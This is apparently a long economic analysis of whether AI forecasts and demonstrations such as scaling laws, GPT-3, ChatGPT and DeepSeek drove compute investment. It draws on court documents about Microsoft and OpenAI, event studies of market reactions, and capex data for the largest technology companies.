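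An investor could take the graph of compute growth as a sign of how much rivals were about to spend, or as proof that the growth had to stop. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, against a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and judged the absolute limits far away. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. At constant prices, a project that starts with $5 million of hardware and needs ten times as much each year would need $1 trillion of hardware after a little over five years.

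OpenAI's researchers addressed the analysis to policymakers and asked them to prepare for rapid progress. In a later addendum, they recommended more public funding for academic research. It is unknown whether the analysis also influenced a private budget. It does not appear in the public portions of Scott's 2019 email or in the passages reporters have quoted from Microsoft's 2019 board memo.

The addendum also contains evidence against a strong link between beliefs and compute. From 1959 to 2012, the compute used in prominent results doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law, and periods of enthusiasm and disappointment about AI had only a small effect on it. But training was cheap in those decades, so researchers seldom had to persuade an investor before running a larger experiment, whereas by 2019 they did.

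### Microsoft's first billion

On June 12, 2019, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019) that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's other AI group while they competed over what he called game-playing stunts. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, he became "very, very worried".

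Scott's evidence was BERT, Google's language model. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version, which had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft began. Google had since started using such models in its products, and Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Scott also found the auto-complete in Gmail "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

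Nadella forwarded the email that day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, writing that it explained why he wanted "us to do this". In July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

By the standard set out above, this is the strongest evidence in the early record. A few weeks before the deal, Scott, an executive with a say in the decision, privately told his chief executive that he was worried about a system already in use. However, that demonstration came from a rival. OpenAI had worked on Dota to impress people, but Scott mentioned game playing only as something that had not impressed him.

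The email can't have started the deal, although Confino (2024) wrote that the exchange "would ultimately kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and Nadella's note reads as if he already wanted to invest. Scott's argument probably mattered more for getting the deal approved than for starting it.

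Scott and Hood also wrote a memo that June asking the board to approve the investment. GeekWire reported on it during the trial. Scott warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. He argued that an in-house program would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked experienced people. He also wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show what Microsoft needed to build.

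OpenAI had created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and in July Hood wrote that the cap was too high to matter much. She also expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure if OpenAI succeeded. Under the agreement, OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, so part of Microsoft's investment would come back as payment for the use of its computers. Microsoft could therefore profit without sharing OpenAI's beliefs about AGI. Altman's statement in the joint press release called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history, but the internal correspondence that is public is mainly about Google, infrastructure and cloud revenue.

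Nadella gave a somewhat different reason in his deposition for the Musk case. He said he and Scott drove the decision because they found OpenAI's research on large language models more promising than the alternatives. The two explanations are compatible, as BERT had shown how useful language models could be. But the documents from 2019 are better evidence of the reasons for the decision at the time, and their public parts discuss Microsoft's weakness more than OpenAI's promise.

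### The scaling-law paper and GPT-3

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling-law paper can't have caused Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, which came six months earlier. According to GeekWire's account of the trial, the two companies built their first joint AI supercomputer within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. The money for a much larger training run was therefore in place by about the time the paper came out.

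Kaplan and colleagues' findings could still influence how OpenAI used the machine. They had concluded that a developer with more compute should put most of it into a larger model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In the GPT-3 paper, released in May 2020, OpenAI's researchers cited the scaling results as a reason to expect more from larger models. They also found that the loss stayed close to the predicted curve as compute increased another hundredfold. On that curve, an increase of that size cuts the loss by about 21 percent.

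A 21 percent lower loss would mean little to most investors, but GPT-3 made the gain visible by writing fluent text and learning new tasks from a few examples in the prompt.

OpenAI already had the scaling results, so any effect of publishing them would have to show up at other laboratories. DeepMind researchers gave some testimony of such an effect in their 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla, where they wrote that the field had been training ever larger models as a result of the relationship that Kaplan and colleagues had found. This is better evidence than an interview, since the researchers worked at a rival laboratory and made the claim in a technical paper. But they also had a reason to stress the earlier work's influence, because they were about to correct it. They showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data, and that the same compute would give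 a better result with a smaller model and more text. Their remark is about how large developers made their models, not how much they were willing to spend.

Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3 in September 2020, and in March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. The timing suggests that GPT-3 contributed to the decision to invest, but the documents don't establish this. The 2019 agreement had already given Microsoft an option to invest a second $1 billion. In the surviving message from the negotiations, Altman, who was seeking the investment, told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

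### The ten billion dollars of 2023

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release on November 30, 2022, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. But the court record shows that Microsoft was considering the investment well before the release. In April 2022, as the company prepared for the investment, Nadella wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to end up as IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Negotiations with OpenAI began that summer, while it was still building ChatGPT.

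In notes from 2022, Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, recorded $100 million in revenue as the goal her colleagues cited most often. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted the company to reach that goal before they could justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales team in response. Murati wrote the notes at the time and later testified about them under oath, so they are good evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed about Microsoft's conditions, although she had heard of those conditions through Altman. Such a condition makes spending endogenous even without a published forecast, because the investment depends on revenue that the company can work to raise.

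In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a private memo that put the return on a cumulative $13 billion investment in OpenAI at $92 billion, about seven times the outlay. GeekWire describes this figure as a projection, while Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target. The difference matters because a target is what Microsoft hoped or was entitled to earn, not necessarily what it expected. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

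ChatGPT may well have made the final decision easier or affected its terms, but its clearest effect in the documents is on what followed. In mid-January Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would begin charging for subscriptions, and two weeks later Altman told him that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people for lack of capacity. That shortage was a reason to buy more computers, whatever OpenAI believed about the distant future.

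### Pitches, earnings calls and essays after ChatGPT

Anthropic included a forecast in its 2023 fundraising deck. AIwire (2023), summarizing documents obtained by TechCrunch, reported that the company was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In the deck, Anthropic predicted that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy and claimed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

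An investor who accepts the second claim has to invest before seeing how the technology develops, or miss the only companies that will matter. If many investors accept it, the leading companies receive more money and are more likely to pull ahead, so the claim could be partly self-fulfilling. But the deck is weak evidence that anyone acted on the claim. Anthropic had raised half the sum from an unnamed investor before it wrote this version, and investors in a young company also judge its staff, products and price.

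By 2024 the largest buyers of compute were public companies whose executives had to defend their budgets to shareholders every quarter. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that the company could find other uses for the infrastructure if demand for AI disappointed. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors the same month that he would rather build capacity too early than too late, because new sites take so long to prepare.

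This reasoning lets a forecast affect spending even when the buyer thinks it is probably wrong. Let p be the probability that demand arrives, L the loss from having too little capacity if it does, and W the waste from having too much if it doesn't. Building is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + L).

Suppose a company would lose nine times as much by not building when demand comes as by building when it doesn't. It should then build whenever it thinks the chance of demand is above 10 percent. A forecast that raises its estimate from 5 to 15 percent would change its decision, even though it still expects the demand not to come. The same forecast would not change the decision of a company whose estimate was already 40 percent. Earnings calls are weaker evidence of motive than private emails because executives use them to justify spending they have already planned. Still, a chief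 executive who misleads shareholders risks a lawsuit, and the argument for building fits Scott's private worry in 2019 about falling behind a rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024, is the best-known public forecast associated with an investment fund. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, extended past trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and predicted training clusters costing a trillion dollars by 2030. His fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

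In this case the forecaster, the forecast and the money are easy to identify. Aschenbrenner was already starting the firm when he published the essays, with backing from the technology investors Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They may have heard the argument from him in person, but they can't have been responding to its publication. Later investors could have been responding to the essays or to the fund's returns. The fund trades mainly in listed shares. When it buys a share from another investor, the issuing company receives nothing, so any effect on purchases of compute has to work through share prices.

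In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest their resources. If they put more compute and data into a known recipe, they could expect a better model, whereas money spent on open-ended research might yield nothing. His account would explain how a scaling law can raise budgets without promising any particular product, since it lowers the risk that further spending is wasted and so makes a large request easier to approve. But Sutskever was looking back over several years, and he had an interest in describing scaling as the cautious choice of the past because he was presenting his own start-up as one that would succeed through new research.

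Amodei told Patel in February 2026 why Anthropic was buying less compute than his own forecast seemed to call for. He thought extremely capable systems might be only one to three years away, but Anthropic has to commit to compute well before it knows its revenue, and it could go bankrupt if growth came a year later than he expected. For example, a company with $10 billion in revenue that expects $100 billion the next year might commit to $60 billion of compute. If the growth came a year late, the company would owe six times its revenue.

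His remarks are fairly good evidence of how he thinks about the decision, because he makes it himself and was admitting to a limit that investors might not welcome. In his account, Anthropic's own revenue forecast limits its spending. His more publicized predictions about capability have less influence because they don't provide money to pay suppliers. This suggests that, in a model of spending, the strength of the feedback depends on how soon capability turns into sales.

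### Public timeline forecasts

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within about two years while companies build ever larger data centers. None of the emails, memos or testimony above links the scenario to a purchase. That is only weak evidence that it had no effect, because nearly all of them are about decisions that companies made before it appeared.

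Showing that the scenario affected spending would require a document such as a budget proposal or board minutes, from 2025 or later, in which someone cited it as a reason to buy. Companies seldom release such papers unless a court makes them. An increase in spending after April 2025 would prove little, since developers must already have ordered much of the capacity that opened in the following year. The scenario could also have lowered spending rather than raised it, since its authors meant it as a warning.

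Private timeline claims are better documented. Brockman wrote that he was persuading potential backers that AGI could arrive within ten years, and Sutskever included a timeline in his request for GPUs. In both cases, the forecaster was talking directly to someone with money and stood to gain from persuading them.

### How far to trust the record

The table grades each record as evidence for the reason it gives.

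| Decision | Kind of record | Reason given | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk approves more GPUs, 2017 | Private emails and messages | Results with Dota; need for larger experiments | Strong |
| Microsoft declines the Dota deal, 2017 | Private emails | Cost | Strong |
| Microsoft invests $1 billion, 2019 | Private email and board memo | Google's lead in training and using language models | Strong |
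| Microsoft invests up to $2 billion, 2021 | Seller's email | Commercial returns | Weak |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion, 2023 | Notes, email, board memo, testimony | Revenue, expected return, fear of dependence | Moderate |
| Investors back Anthropic, 2023 | Pitch deck, second-hand | Early leaders will be impossible to catch | Weak |
| Alphabet and Meta raise spending, 2024 | Earnings calls | Underinvesting is the greater risk | Moderate |
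| Anthropic limits its purchases, 2026 | Interview with the decision-maker | Late revenue could bankrupt it | Moderate |

Lawyers chose most of the private documents, and they were not trying to explain spending on compute. GeekWire notes that the filings from the Musk case are a partial record selected to support his claims, and OpenAI chose the emails on its website to rebut him. Both sides cared mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so they had little reason to exaggerate or hide the influence of a scaling law, but also no reason to release a document that discussed one. The verdict doesn't settle why Microsoft invested, because the jurors had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

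Scott's email became public through the case against Google, as Quartz reported. That case centered on Google's power over its rivals, so it makes sense that the visible passages compare Microsoft with Google. Most of the rest is redacted. The redacted text could mention OpenAI's forecasts or early scaling results, so we can conclude very little from their absence in the public copy.

The evidence is also biased toward OpenAI and Microsoft, because their partnership became valuable enough to fight over in court and the litigation produced the documents. Investors who heard similar forecasts but did not invest have mostly left no public record, nor have the laboratories that failed to raise money. Counting only the deals that went ahead would therefore overestimate how often forecasts and demonstrations lead to investment.

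Hindsight affects even honest witnesses' accounts. In his deposition, Nadella recalled that Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI rather than rely on OpenAI. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), after OpenAI had become the world's most valuable private company, Nadella recalled Gates telling him that Nadella would burn the billion dollars. Gates may have said both, but a warning that the money would be wasted makes a better story once the investment has paid off. Nadella also said in the interview that it had not been hard to convince anyone that the area was important. But in court, where it helped Microsoft's case to have taken a great risk on an unproven laboratory, he told the jury that the investments had worked out "because we took the risk".

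## How markets reacted to AI demonstrations and forecasts

Market prices can help establish whether a new AI system or a published forecast changed investors' beliefs. They record what investors were willing to pay at the time, whereas witnesses may remember a decision differently once they know its results. Whether those beliefs then changed spending on compute is a separate question, because most investors who trade shares don't buy chips.

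### How an event study works

An event study compares an asset's price just before and just after some news, and subtracts the change that the general market would explain. For a share, the simplest version is

abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

where beta is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. If a share with a beta of 1.5 falls 10 percent on a day when the market falls 2 percent, the market explains 3 points of the fall and the abnormal return is −7 percent. Researchers then check how often the share moves that much on days without such news.

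The method measures only how investors react to news they didn't expect. If they already expected an impressive model, its release may leave the price unchanged even though they care a great deal about AI progress. Researchers must also choose how many days to include. A longer window captures leaks and slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

### Share prices after ChatGPT and later releases

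*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) studied US public companies after the release of ChatGPT. It estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could affect, based on its employees' jobs. A portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed, so that general market movements largely cancelled out, gained 5 percent in two weeks. The effect was stronger for companies with more data. A revised version with a fourth author, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), put the gain at 0.44 percent a day, or about 4.5 percent over ten trading days.

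This is good evidence that a demonstration changed beliefs about which companies would profit from AI. But it comes from a single release, and the same two weeks included a US inflation report and a Federal Reserve meeting, which could have affected the two groups of companies differently. The gain also went to companies that might use AI to save labor, most of which were not about to train a model.

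In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied stock returns around many AI releases by leading developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured AI use through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 language models, and called a company exposed if its share price tended to rise when AI use grew quickly. Over the five days around a release, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7 percent. The gap shrank to 0.9 percent, and became only weakly significant, after they adjusted for company size and other traits that help predict returns.

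The most exposed companies gained an extra 0.34 percent a week even in weeks without major releases, compared with 0.60 percent over the full period. Investors were therefore learning about AI from more than new models. Sales figures, customers' experience and published forecasts could all have contributed, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked mainly at US government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any AI company's profits. They reasoned that AI news should affect even these bonds if investors thought AI might transform the whole economy. They examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, bond yields (the annual returns available at current prices) fell by an average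 of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the fall by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. Within 15 trading days of a release, chance would produce a result this strong about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With a window of 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent, which is too high to rule out chance.

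They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the first group. This doesn't show that the forecasts moved yields, since forecasters and bond traders could both have been reacting to the new model.

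The fall in yields is puzzling because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so news of faster growth should normally raise yields. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi considered, the fall would mean that investors had lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points per release, or had come to think an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, less likely. Kung and Paron dispute the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. One alternative is that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields instead rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

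Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction to AI model releases in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. This is compatible with Borri and colleagues' result, because a release can move value from some companies to others without changing the total. It also does not rule out an effect on Nvidia, since investors may have expected most of these models before their release.

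### From share prices to data centers

A higher share price can increase investment by making capital cheaper. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. Its existing owners give up about 9 percent of the company. If optimism about AI first doubles the company's value to $200 billion, they give up less than 5 percent for the same data center. The smaller dilution may justify a project that wasn't worthwhile before. Lenders also tend to offer better terms to a company with a high market value, because it could sell shares to repay them.

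This matters most for start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have depended on selling shares. For years the largest technology companies could pay for data centers out of their profits, but in 2026 they had borrowed more than $400 billion by July, according to Mint. Andrews and Farboodi found that corporate bond yields also fell around the releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would save $400 million a year in interest on $400 billion of debt. The companies planned to spend $900 billion in 2026, so that saving could hardly have changed their plans.

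*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) offers some evidence of a link between share prices and investment. It measured how closely companies' share prices had followed AI news up to September 2025 and compared this with their capex over the next three quarters. After accounting for spending the year before, companies whose shares had followed AI news more closely by one standard deviation had about 9.6 percent higher capex. Cheaper capital could explain this, but investors may instead have recognized which companies were about to build, in which case the shares followed AI news because of the coming investment.

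In 2026, share prices and spending plans also moved in opposite directions. In February, LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) reported that new capital spending forecasts from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had unsettled investors and deepened a fall in technology shares. In July, Mint reported that shares of the largest AI companies had dropped 15 percent since June, while the companies planned to raise spending to $1.4 trillion in 2027. The companies evidently didn't need their share prices to rise every month to plan more spending, but they may still have needed the high valuations of the previous few years, which a 15 percent fall left mostly intact.

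### DeepSeek's cheap model

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1. DeepSeek also reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the main training runs, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures, which also left out the cost of earlier research.

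On Monday, January 27, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent. The usual explanation is that investors had assumed AI progress would require enormous numbers of chips and now doubted it.

The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent that day, but an event study that subtracted this decline would understate the reaction. Nvidia made up more than 6 percent of the index, so its own fall accounted for about 1 of the 1.5 percentage points.

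The delay between R1's release and the market reaction makes it harder to say what investors were reacting to. By then, R1 had been publicly available for a week, and DeepSeek had published most of its cost figures in December. Taboga suggests that prices moved once outside analyses and figures on R1's adoption had spread. If so, investors were reacting to public discussion of the model as well as to the demonstration itself.

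A later Chinese release supports the idea that Nvidia fell because of the cost claims. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best models but not especially cheap. Over the two trading days around its release, the S&P 500 again lost 1.5 percent, but Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent. Rival Chinese laboratories lost the most, with Zhipu AI down 35 percent. Taboga doesn't treat either set of price changes as a causal estimate, because companies reported earnings in both periods and renewed fighting between the US and Iran coincided with the second.

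Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected lower spending were wrong. Eight days after the crash, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, up from $53 billion in 2024. It eventually spent $91 billion. The combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was 69 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

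Taboga attributes the increase in spending to people using much more AI as it became cheaper, just as more efficient steam engines once increased demand for coal. The companies may also have been following existing plans. Spending might have risen even faster without DeepSeek's R1, so the increase doesn't rule out a negative effect.

The cheaper-capital argument also helps explain why the crash did little to stop construction. The companies that buy Nvidia's chips lost much less than Nvidia did. On the day of the crash, Alphabet fell 4.2 percent and Microsoft 2.1 percent, while Amazon was almost unchanged and Meta rose 1.9 percent. These companies could therefore still raise money on nearly the same terms as before.

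### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment-research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI replaces office workers so fast that unemployment passes 10 percent, consumers cut their spending and share prices collapse. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. The report came with no new AI system or test result, so it is much closer than DeepSeek's release to a pure test of whether publishing a claim about the future can move prices.

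On Monday the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent. The scenario had described AI agents undermining the businesses of companies including DoorDash and American Express, and press reports linked it to falls of several percent in their shares. IBM's shares fell about 13 percent.

Anthropic's announcement the same day explains IBM's fall better than Citrini's memo does. Anthropic said its coding tool could help companies modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many of them run on IBM's mainframes. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory event study centered on February 24, found that companies that maintain older software systems had an average abnormal return of about −6.4 percent. Its window included the previous trading day, so it covered both the first session after Citrini's memo and Anthropic's announcement. The losses were largest where faster modernization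 most directly threatened revenue, which fits news about a product better than general alarm about unemployment.

Investors also had to consider trade policy, because the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday and he had announced new ones over the weekend. Software shares had been falling for weeks on fears about AI agents, so some of Monday's selling may have been part of that trend.

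None of this easily explains why investors would sell DoorDash and American Express in particular. The best test would compare the companies Citrini named with similar companies it didn't name. If the named companies' shares fell further, the memo probably caused the difference. It could have done so even if it contained no new information, because a trader who expects others to sell after reading a memo has a reason to sell first.

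Even a clear effect on those shares would be weak evidence of an effect on compute spending, because DoorDash and American Express don't build large AI systems. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which do, had already announced their 2026 budgets before Citrini's memo appeared. Meta raised its forecast in April from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, but nothing connects that decision to the memo. A frightening scenario about AI could even encourage investment in the companies that sell AI, since the scenario assumes that the technology works.

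### What investment implies about expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter instead started from spending and inferred the beliefs behind it. They asked how much more productive the AI sector would have to become for the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even.

In 2022 the companies spent $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assumed that this just replaced the quarter of their AI capital that wore out each year, which implies a stock of 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. In their model, if productivity rises by a factor B, the most profitable stock of capital rises by the same factor. The companies must pay for the additional capital and then replace a quarter of the larger stock each year. Over four years this comes to

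total investment = 620 × (1.75B − 0.75), in billions of dollars.

Wachter and Wachter put total investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which gives a B of about 2.7. If the companies had kept spending $155 billion a year, B would have been 1, meaning no boom.

They then allowed for further booms of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030. This gives a 25 percent chance of no further boom, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. AI adds about 5 percent to total economic output with no further boom, about 20 percent with one and about 58 percent with two.

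Only the 2.7 figure comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50 percent chance of a boom because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. They supported the choice with published forecasts, including a Metaculus median of about 2028 for general AI and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. By the end of 2025 the companies had spent only $607 billion of the $2,452 billion in investment. The figure for 2026 came mainly from company guidance, and Wachter and Wachter made their own estimate for 2027 from contracts and company statements.

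### Why investment may not be independent evidence

Citing the factor of 2.7 in support of forecasts of rapid AI progress is circular if those forecasts persuaded companies to invest. The forecasts would raise investment, an economist would infer high expected productivity from the investment, and the forecasters would cite the economist. Citing the 50 percent chance is more directly circular, because published forecasts helped to justify it.

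The size of the problem depends on how much investment the forecasts caused. Suppose that some of the spending above $155 billion a year was a response to published forecasts, and that the companies had no other evidence to justify it. Applying Wachter and Wachter's formula to the rest gives a smaller boom:

| Share of extra spending caused by forecasts | Boom factor implied by the rest |
|---|---|
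| 0% | 2.7 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Executives' stated reasons, such as fear of falling behind a rival, don't provide a percentage.

The same problem affects anyone who uses investment to judge whether a boom is coming. If companies have good information of their own, they might invest heavily with probability 0.8 when a boom is coming and 0.4 when it isn't. An observer who sees heavy investment should double their estimate of the odds of a boom. If companies only follow a published forecast, they are equally likely to invest in either case, so an observer who has read the forecast learns nothing more from the spending.

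Wachter and Wachter's best reply is that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending. Managers with that much to lose should check a forecast against their own sales, customers' usage and test results before acting on it, and outsiders can't see most of that information. On this view, the investment is evidence even if a forecast first suggested it, because the managers could have rejected the forecast.

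This is a strong answer to the charge that the spending is only hype, but it doesn't fully remove the circularity. The threat of bankruptcy suggests that managers sincerely believe in the boom, but it doesn't show that they formed that belief independently. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method identifies the boom managers believe in, which may not be real. Telecommunications companies also risked bankruptcy in the late 1990s when they laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed in the near term.

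Competition can also push total spending too high if each company invests as though it will win most of the market. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it expected to be the only survivor. The implied factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each company still seemed to expect a large boom. They also note that cautious managers may invest too little, in which case 2.7 would be an underestimate.

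Contracts with customers may not be much firmer evidence than managers' beliefs, because some of the largest customers are AI laboratories. Wachter and Wachter based their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of its chips. Both laboratories have relied on money from investors who expected rapid AI progress. If forecasts helped persuade those investors, Amazon's orders also depend partly on those forecasts.

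## What the spending record shows, and rival explanations for it

If published claims about AI raised spending, budgets should have grown faster after the claims appeared than before. Whether they did depends on what counts as AI spending, because the training compute of the largest models, the cost of training them and the capital expenditure of large technology companies have grown at different rates and changed pace at different times.

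### Compute, training costs and capex

Training compute has the longest record. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 milestone systems going back to 1952. Their training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months until around 2010, in line with OpenAI's earlier analysis. It then doubled every 4 to 9 months as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Epoch AI later found that the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

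Costs have grown more slowly than compute, because a dollar buys more compute over time. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of frontier training runs rose 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023. They used an amortized cost, which includes a run's electricity and only the value its chips lose during the run, not their full price. By this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million, but buying the hardware cost about $800 million. Cloud rental rates give costs about twice as high as the amortized ones on average, which probably explains why other published estimates for GPT-4 are near $80 million. The amortized cost is the right one for judging whether a model paid for itself, but the purchase cost is a better guide to how much money someone had to risk.

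According to a column in The Irish Times, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025, and forecast $801 billion for 2026. This spending equalled 38 percent of their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate before any investment) in 2020 and nearly 69 percent in 2025, and is forecast to reach 113 percent in 2026.

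Other published totals differ, partly because they cover different companies. Fortune (2026) and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) leave out Oracle, while Mint counts a wider group. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers the same five companies as Van Nieuwerburgh but adds new finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Totals also differ because the companies revise their plans during the year.

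| Count | Companies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, in The Irish Times | Five | $416bn | $801bn (company forecasts) |
| Epoch AI | Same five, with finance leases | Nearly $500bn | $770bn (trend) |
| Fortune, April | Four | About $410bn | Over $700bn |
| Fitzgerald, October | Four | – | $720–740bn (company guidance) |
| Mint, July | Wider group | $450bn | $900bn |

By the end of September 2026, Fitzgerald's four companies had already spent more than $515 billion. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84 percent more than in the same quarter a year earlier.

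Capex also leaves out some of the construction. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes Hyperion, a Meta data center costing about $30 billion. Meta began the project as sole owner, then sold 80 percent of it to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion to build it. Meta will rent the site from 2029, so most of the cost never enters Meta's capex. But capex also includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers that have little to do with AI.

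### Training compute after the scaling-law papers

Frontier training compute had been growing quickly for about a decade before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law in 2020. This is a serious problem for the claim that scaling forecasts started the race for compute.

Epoch AI tested whether the growth rate had changed by comparing a single exponential trend with trends that break at some date. For frontier models, a trend with a break fitted better in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. The break was a slowdown, probably around 2018, though the date is uncertain. Growth afterwards was about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI left out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, because their unusually large training runs distort the trend. Including them lowers the later growth rate to about 3.3-fold a year.

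The scaling-law paper was about language models, so its effect should be clearest there. But growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around June 2020, just after GPT-3 came out. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models had started small and grew unusually fast until they caught up with the largest systems in other fields.

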